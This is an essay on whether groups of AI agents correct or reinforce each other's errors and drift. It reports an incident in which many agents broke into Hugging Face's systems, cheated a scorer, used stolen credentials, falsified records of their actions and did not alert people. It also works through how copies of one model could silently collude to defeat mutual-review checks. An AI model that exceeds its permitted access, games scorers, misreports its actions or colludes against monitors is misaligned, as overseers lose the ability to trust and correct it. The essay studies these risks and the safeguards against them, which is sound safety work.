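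One agent wrote that breaking into outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) presents this as the prevailing logic. The reasoning resembles how models in laboratory debates give in to a unanimous group. The table doesn't show how common it was, because it has no category for following others. The sudden rise in participation doesn't show this either, since hundreds of agents may have copied one another, or each may have seen the same opportunity once someone had shown that it was real.

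### Who objected

The agents often recognised that something was wrong but rarely objected. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found many statements that the attack or other cheating was not an intended part of the task, and no case in which an agent decided that it was.

One agent decided to stay out of the attack after it came across files that another agent had apparently uploaded to Hugging Face and recognised them as malicious. The investigators do not describe it warning the other agent or trying to change its mind. If over 90% of the 533 active agents joined, at most 53 did not, and this is the only one whose refusal the investigators explain. Some of the others may have been busy with something else.

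Another agent could have shut down or deleted Hugging Face's machines. It held back because of the ethical risk, but it kept using the access it had gained illegitimately.

No agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to report because the conversation had no user, and they did not look for another way. A few turned to the board, which they treated as a reasonable authority. One of these had seen a private key in some logs and called on the other agents for urgent containment. Axios likewise describes agents asking each other what was allowed.

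These numbers suggest that even a large group may not include anyone who will speak up. If each of the 700 attackers had an independent 1% chance of alerting a person, the chance that none of them would do so is 0.99^700, or less than one in a thousand. So either the individual chance was far below 1%, or the same things held all of them back. Those could include their shared training or the lack of an obvious way to reach anyone. In either case, another thousand copies would not have helped much.

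### When one agent stopped another

In the clearest case of restraint, an agent that had gained the means to send email thought of writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It wondered whether this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, so it described the idea on the board and asked the other agents to consent or veto.

Another agent vetoed the request, reasoning that the email would probably be unwelcome and would amount to social engineering outside the test. The first agent accepted the veto, noted the reason and did not send the email.

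Peer correction worked here as its proponents describe it. One copy raised a doubt, a second objected and gave a reason, and the first changed its plan. This spared the intended recipient an email from a group of hackers. The objection also went beyond the group's own interest, which was to get the data.

But the correction was narrow. The first agent already suspected that the email was wrong, so its peer only strengthened a scruple it already had. The second agent also advised it to get the data from Hugging Face directly and, judging by its name on the board, was the same agent that found the way into Hugging Face. It apparently drew the line at approaching a person under false pretences, but not at breaking into a company's computers. If both agents had learned that line in training, the veto is an example of peers restoring a default, and the attack shows what happens where the default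 is weak.

Agents also restrained each other to keep the work organised. They asked each other to hold off using shared resources, and Cotra says in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that agents mostly obeyed such requests. One agent wanted to take over a job from a teammate that had stopped responding. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected. The teammate later thanked it. Another agent announced a high-stakes plan, gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto it and treated their silence as consent.

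The agents sometimes corrected factual errors too. Their working environments occasionally restarted without warning, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. Several agents then reported restarts with plenty of memory free, and the group dropped the theory. When one agent confidently predicted the next wave of restarts, others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. They were less successful with a later prediction. Several agents hurried their plans because of it, but the wave did not come when predicted.

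The agents gave up a false theory about restarts within days but kept their false belief about the scorer, possibly because they could observe a restart but not how the scorer treated an answer after submission. They had also found no way to check by observation whether the project itself was acceptable, and most did not look for one.

### Pressure in the other direction

Peers talked agents into things more often than out of them, at least in the cases Wijk and colleagues describe. Much of the agents' research depended on volunteers whose experiments could ruin their own chance of completing their exercise. Some agents tried to recruit others with little budget left.

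One agent with a very large budget hesitated to run an experiment that would help the team but meant giving up its own chance. Others urged it to go ahead. It had seen its answer and, because of a false belief about the scorer, believed it was poisoned, so it decided that its chance was probably worth nothing anyway and that the sacrifice was rational.

A second agent had promised to take part in such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had nothing to lose, that the result could save hundreds of agents, and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness" favoured going through with it. The records suggest that it did, though the investigators could not confirm this.

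A third agent resisted, even though it had invented one kind of risky experiment and inspired others to try it. When its own turn came, it withdrew because it estimated that the test had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its result and would teach the group little. Agents could therefore say no to their peers, though this one did so to protect its own score.

The agents in these exchanges appealed to moral ideas such as fairness, promises and the good of the many, but they applied them almost entirely to each other. One worried that keeping a discovery to itself would be unfair to agents with deadlines, although it also noted that its task had not asked the agents to help one another and that the board was risky. Social anchoring relies on this kind of mutual obligation, but here it held agents to the group's project.

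### Whether copies can act as opponents

In *The Pando Problem*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit questions whether operators can avoid this by having one copy look for faults in another's work. The essay is named after a grove of some 47,000 genetically identical aspens that share one root system. Many safety schemes treat AI systems as separate players in a game, and Kulveit argues that the success of these schemes depends on whether the players really are separate.

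Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence, with a point for each hit. A real contest is hard because whatever controls the right hand knows too much about the left, but staging something that looks like a fight is easy. Museum staff who watched the editor attack the cataloguer's theory might likewise be watching a staged fight, even if neither copy meant to deceive anyone.

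The essay then argues that similar systems could coordinate without communicating. If a system expects another with the same training to act a certain way, that is evidence that it will act that way itself. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. A system that followed it would therefore consider that its choice and the other system's tend to match.

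A simple example shows how this could undermine a check. Suppose the cataloguer and the editor each know of a fault in the other's work. A copy that reports a fault gains 1 point, and the copy it reports loses 3. If their choices are independent, each copy is always a point better off reporting. Now suppose each expects the other to make the same choice as itself with a probability of q:

expected points from reporting = 1 − 3q

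expected points from staying silent = −3(1 − q)

A copy can expect to lose fewer points by staying silent than by reporting whenever q is above two-thirds. When q is 90%, the expected loss is 1.7 points for reporting and 0.3 for staying silent. The two copies would then protect each other without having agreed to. This assumes they care about points, because a copy that only wanted an accurate catalogue would report the fault anyway.

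*The Pando Problem* supports this possibility with analogies and arguments rather than experiments. The Hugging Face incident supports part of it. Agents from nearly identical backgrounds began cooperating almost immediately, often understood messages that seemed too terse to follow, and gave up their own chances for what they called the "collective". Wijk and colleagues saw hardly any free-riding.

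In other respects the agents behaved like separate parties. They bargained, broke agreements, complained about each other and sometimes put their own score first. They also had a message board, so the incident does not show coordination without communication. Their frequent use of "we" proves little, because a single agent often wrote "we" when it meant only itself. Most importantly, OpenAI had not assigned any of them to check the others, so although the incident makes Kulveit's worry more plausible, it did not test this kind of check.

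### Other explanations for the silence

An impossible exercise may push an agent towards cheating regardless of how the agents around it behave. Cotra says that the overwhelming majority of active agents on the board had impossible exercises, and that their training had made them very persistent. But she also mentions that some agents with solvable exercises took part. One solved its exercise legitimately, then used its result to confirm that the group's shortcut gave the right answer.

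Training may have encouraged cooperation directly. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, and they may have mistaken messages on the board for instructions. The agents also shared an interest, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped nearly all of them. A group of people with the same incentive might not have corrected itself either.

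How the group formed also matters. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. Most of those 1,200 had gone looking for a way to cheat. An agent that accepted failure, or worked patiently on a solvable exercise, would probably never have found the board. Any group formed this way will have few objectors, even if objectors are common elsewhere.

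The transcripts came only from agents that had used the board, so there is no comparison with similar agents working alone, which may have cheated just as readily. Lone agents would probably have done less damage, though. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would have been unlikely to reach. The incident is therefore good evidence that working together can make misbehaving agents more capable, but weaker evidence that it causes misbehavior.

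This is also only one incident, and incident reports leave out the groups in which a peer stopped the trouble early. OpenAI could learn more by repeating the exercises in a sealed system, assigning some agents to watch for misconduct and giving them an easy way to reach a person.

### Reviewers with orders to look for faults

The investigation gives some idea of how well assigned reviewers might do. Wijk and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts. About 5% of the attackers ran on the same model. Unlike the agents on the board, these reviewers had explicit instructions to look for deception, attempts to evade security and other misconduct.

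The investigators found much of the wrongdoing, including most of the episodes described above, so a shared model did not prevent them from noticing it when asked. But an early search for deception missed the agents' attempts to falsify records of their actions, which were later found in at least 96 transcripts. The falsified entries that the investigators noticed were small tests, and they could have missed more skilful ones.

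The reviewers' poor judgement was a bigger problem than their failure to notice things. The investigators write that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of its errors, although better instructions helped somewhat.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to take a plainly deceptive step against Hugging Face, and the reviewer's account did not make clear that the step was malicious. When the investigators asked another agent to re-examine the behaviour, it replied that the first reviewer might even have overstated the problem. One of its reasons for leniency was that the original agent had obtained approval from the board, which meant the consent of the group under investigation.

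## What an anchor outside the group adds

The agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes asked on their message board whether a plan was acceptable, but the replies could only reflect the group's own opinion. An outside anchor adds input that the group did not produce. In the ten-peer model, an outside pull (h) reduced even the drift that all the peers shared, but the pull and its correct direction were both assumptions of the model. In practice, the pull has to come from a source such as another developer's model, an agent with fixed conduct, a test or a person.

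### A partner from another developer

If the museum moved the editor to another company's model, the editor would bring different training to the catalogue, although models from different developers still share many mistakes. It might also change the cataloguer in ways unrelated to the forger.

Ko and Geiping tested *mixed-play* debates, in which the two speakers run on different models. They used 17 pairs of models and the same 20 topics as in their debates between copies of a single model. On average, two models' final messages were 23.6% closer together after they debated each other than after each debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68.0% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. Some of this convergence may be trivial, because two speakers in one conversation are discussing the same points.

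Some models moved further than others. The researchers measured how far each model moved along a line from where it usually ends up to where its partner usually ends up, with 0 meaning it stayed put and 1 meaning it went all the way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. Claude Haiku also moved less than its partner in every pairing, though only barely less than Qwen.

These values probably overstate the influence, because each model's usual endpoint is uncertain. For example, if a model's debates end at random one metre to the left or right of a spot, and its partner's debates always end two metres in front of that spot, then the model's average position, measured from either side, is 20% of the way to the partner even if the partner has no effect on it.

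However, ratings of the messages support the idea that habits spread. Models paired with Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku often does. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering. Opinions also shifted unevenly. GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it, while Grok remained strongly supportive throughout.

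A mixed group can therefore adopt the bias of whichever model influences the others most, and nothing in these results suggests that the most influential model is the one most often right. An editor running on a model that tends to flatter might even increase the cataloguer's loop gain.

### Whether mixed groups get more answers right

Whether a mixed group does better depends on what it is compared with. If one model gets 80% of questions right and another gets 60%, a mixed group that scores 72% beats their 70% average but does worse than the better model alone.

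*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups that mixed three small models with the average of groups that each used only one. Four agents in a mixed group did as well as sixteen in a single-model group, and two were enough if they also had different personas. Giving agents different personas without mixing models was less useful. On a set of science questions, it made the agents' text more varied than mixing models did, but accuracy after debate fell from 81.6% to 81.0%, while mixing models raised it to 83.3%.

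Mixed groups look less impressive when compared with the best uniform group. *PACE* (2026) re-examines a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which randomly assigned each agent's reply to GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. Mixing beat the average of the two models in all four debate formats but beat the better model in only three. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li and colleagues found that most mixed groups scored between the worst and best uniform groups.

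The results of mixing models can also vary widely. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports on groups of ten agents, five on each of two models, answering hard mathematics questions. A group of Llama and Ministral agents got 62.0% right after debate, compared with 39.3% for Llama alone and 20.7% for Ministral alone. But a group of Qwen and Llama agents got 33.7%, while Qwen alone got 58.8%. This group also did badly when its agents revised their answers without talking to each other, so debate was not the only cause. Agents in mixed groups gave in to their peers about as readily as agents in uniform groups.

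The most direct evidence on correction comes from *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026). When the first majority was wrong, teams of different open models overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. A peer on another model seems to help correct an error that most of the group makes.

Voting made slightly better use of that difference than discussion did. Across 80 teams of three different models, a vote among nine separate answers from the same models averaged 89.4%, while debate averaged 88.4%. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. So the other company's model, like a fresh copy, would probably be most useful if it read the entries before any discussion. As in the debates among copies, none of these experiments began with a model that had already drifted.

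### An agent that never moves

An operator could instead appoint an anchor, an agent that behaves the same way whatever the others do. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tried this in a game about a common resource.

1. Ten agents start with 10 tokens each.
2. In each of ten rounds, every agent decides what share of its tokens to put into a common pool.
3. The game triples the pool and divides it equally among all ten.

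An agent gets back only 0.3 tokens for each token it contributes to the pool, so it does better by keeping its tokens. But if all ten agents contribute everything, everyone's wealth triples. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In some groups, one or two of the ten were simple programs that always contributed everything.

Without these programs, contributions started at around 55% and fell by about 3 percentage points per round. One program almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1 point per round. Letting the agents see each individual's contribution, instead of only the group's average, helped about as much as one program did.

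The agents' behaviour changed more than the reasons they gave. Each agent explained its thinking before deciding. Agents in groups with two programs used words about cooperation as often as agents in groups with none, and mentioned risk slightly less. Their reasoning also changed no more between the first round and the last than it did in groups with no programs.

The researchers then had each agent play a single-round game with nine strangers and no programs, and let it keep only a summary of its beliefs. Agents that had played alongside the programs did not contribute significantly more than the others. Contributions depended most on which model the agent used. Gemini remained generous, DeepSeek contributed about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 contributed very little now that there were no later rounds to benefit from.

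GPT-4.1 behaved differently in one situation, when contributions were public and the group had two programs. It contributed more than it expected from others, and it also contributed more in the final game. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a display for onlookers. That explains the public rounds, but it doesn't explain very well why the agents were still more generous to strangers who knew nothing about their past conduct. Something may have carried over in the summary, or the result may be a chance finding among many comparisons.

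The researchers also conclude that the programs encouraged free-riding, since agents gave less relative to what they expected from the others. This could partly be arithmetic. If eight agents each contribute 60% and two programs contribute 100%, each agent sees the others contribute 69% on average. An agent that correctly expects 69% and gives 60% then counts as a free-rider, though the same contribution would count as fully cooperative in a group without the programs.

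A safeguard may only need to change behaviour, as long as the anchor stays in place. But the operator has to choose the anchor's conduct correctly, because a program that never contributed might have lowered the group's contributions just as steadily. An appointed editor that ran on a language model would also be less firm than these programs, because it would read the cataloguer's messages and respond to them.

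### Why a test can break the circle

The cataloguer and the editor could send a page of the catalogue to a laboratory to test whether the ink is too modern. The result does not depend on what either of them believes, so it can contradict them both.

Suppose the test detects modern ink 90% of the time if there was a forger and 5% of the time if there was not. A negative result is then about a tenth as likely with a forger as without one (10% against 95%). If a group is 95% sure there was a forger, its odds are 19 to 1, and a negative result reduces them to 2 to 1, or 67%. A second, independent negative result lowers the group's confidence to about 17%. Adding a hundred copies that would have believed in the forger whether or not there was one could not change the odds.

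Proofs and computer programs allow similar checks. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step according to fixed rules, whoever wrote it, and running a program on a test case shows whether it produces the right output. But the group usually decides what to check. A valid proof may prove the wrong statement, and the cataloguer may send only the pages that it expects to support its theory.

A group whose members trust each other too much can also give good evidence too little weight. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which every member of a group makes a new, independent measurement of some quantity each round. The members also learn each other's current beliefs and treat them as independent evidence. But those beliefs already include what the members told each other in earlier rounds, so the group counts the same measurements repeatedly.

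Confidence that members repeat to one another leads a group astray only if each round amplifies it. In a group of ten where everyone listens to everyone, each member hears nine others. If members count each other's stated confidence at 20% of face value, the recycled confidence grows by a factor of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 every round, while new measurements add only a fixed amount. The earliest measurements, including their errors, soon outweigh all later ones, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. At 10%, the factor is only 0.9, and the group eventually finds the truth.

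A laboratory result helps only if the cataloguer and the editor give it more weight than each other's confidence. The GPT agents in the thermometer experiment resisted false consensus fairly well, but they had access to an accurate reading every round.

Questions about values and identity have fewer such tests, though some parts of them are factual. If a model claims to be ChatGPT, its developer can check the claim against its records. If the cataloguer argues that exciting theories bring in more visitors, the museum can count visitors. But no measurement can show whether excitement should matter more than accuracy.

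Comparing the cataloguer with its instructions or its default persona can show that its values have changed. Someone still has to decide whether the change was a mistake, and that usually means asking people.

### When people have already heard the answer

Human judgement is an outside anchor only while it is independent of the models. The museum could have the cataloguer write the exhibition labels and then ask visitors whether its guess about the forger is plausible. Many would say yes because they had read the labels. If the developers then trained the next model on those answers, it would learn the cataloguer's guess as if it were independent public opinion.

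Qiu and colleagues apply their threshold to this kind of loop, with one AI that learns from many users who do not talk to each other. The loop amplifies itself when

(number of users) × (the AI's trust in users) × (users' trust in the AI) > 1

With 100 users, this happens once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. The researchers simulated the loop 15 times on each side of the threshold. Below it, at 0.9, the groups converged towards the truth. Above it, at 1.1, every group settled on a false value, even though the users kept making their own measurements. At any given level of trust, more users make the loop stronger, so having many human raters does not guarantee independence. But people may trust a larger crowd less, which would partly offset this effect.

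They also ran a simulation in ordinary language. A hundred agents held opinions taken from a Reddit forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" that the agents believed to be an expert summarised their opinions and sent them the summary. After 200 rounds, the agents had converged near one extreme or the other on all four topics. But the agents and the authority were all copies of GPT-4.1 nano, so the convergence might come from their shared prior as well as from the feedback loop. The agents also received no new evidence, whereas real people sometimes do.

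Real usage data are more mixed. The researchers analysed about 838,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset recorded over a year on a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety on these subjects fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.

The researchers also checked the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. If each version had learned from more recent human text, the feedback loop should strengthen then. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches they could study. In a separate analysis of the most active users, which controlled for user identity, they found declines on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

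Qiu and colleagues describe this evidence as early-stage and do not know why the declines happened. People might use a new version for different things, and their messages can become less varied without their beliefs becoming false. The study is better evidence for the possibility of a loop than for lock-in.

### How fast an AI should learn from its audience

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, ask when an AI that learns from people's beliefs helps those people find the truth. They add an AI to DeGroot's model of opinion averaging:

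new AI belief = ρ × (old AI belief) + (1 − ρ) × (weighted average of people's beliefs)

A low ρ means the AI updates quickly. Each person then combines what their neighbours believe with what the AI tells them. Everyone receives one equally reliable piece of private evidence at the start and none afterwards, so the best possible consensus is the simple average of that evidence.

People may miss this average even without an AI. Suppose the evidence averages 9 in one group and 3 in another group half its size. The best consensus is 7. But if people talk almost entirely to their own group, the larger group has nearly 80% of the influence instead of two-thirds, and the consensus is close to 7.8. In this example, an AI that gives the larger group more than 80% of the weight in its training always makes the error worse.

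When people rely on the AI only a little, giving more weight to the smaller group helps if the groups are moderately segregated, but it overcorrects if they mix freely and causes a different distortion if they hardly mix at all.

Developers rarely know exactly how segregated their users are or how much each group relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that improve the consensus across a wide range of conditions. They prove that such weights exist if the AI updates slowly enough, but that there are practically none below a certain value of ρ. An AI that updates quickly learns from beliefs it has only just influenced, before people's separate evidence has had much effect on it.

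This standard is demanding because the weights have to work for almost any level of reliance on the AI. A fast AI could still help in a particular, well-understood setting. The model also leaves out new evidence, so it cannot show how much people would gain by continuing to check facts themselves.

In the model, specialised AIs improve the consensus on every subject if each one learns only from the group with first-hand knowledge of its subject, and that group relies on it more than others do. Replacing them with one general AI makes the consensus worse on at least one subject. By this reasoning, the museum should update its cataloguer slowly, using the judgements of handwriting experts instead of those of everyone who has read its labels.

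### Models that train on each other's outputs

Models from different developers can also lose their independence, because each new generation trains partly on internet text written by the others. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) simulated this with two small language models in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* They trained one on science questions, the other on school mathematics problems, and both on a shared collection of books. They then retrained the models for up to 15 generations, with varying amounts of text that the two had produced.

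Learning from each other helped when half of the new training data came from the models and half was original. The results below show the *loss* for two versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the right text, so lower is better.

| | At the start | After 15 generations, original data only | After 15 generations, half from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
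| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Each model improved at the other's subject and stayed almost as good at its own. When the models trained only on text they had produced, the mathematics model's loss on its own subject rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

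The models also became more alike with the half-and-half mixture. The similarity of their responses to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have practically the same meaning. With original data only, it fell slightly to 0.70, but their responses to passages from the shared books still became more similar because both models kept training on those books.

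Greater similarity is not necessarily bad. Two students who both learn arithmetic will give more similar answers because more of their answers are right. Vu and colleagues did not measure whether the models also came to make the same mistakes, which matters most when one model is supposed to catch the other's errors. They also started both models from the same pretrained weights, so models from separate developers might converge more slowly.

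This creates a trade-off for the museum. An editor that trains on the cataloguer's work could learn a great deal about old catalogues, but it might also adopt the cataloguer's belief in the forger. The museum could train one editor this way and keep another that never trains on the cataloguer's output, so that at least one would still find the forger theory surprising.
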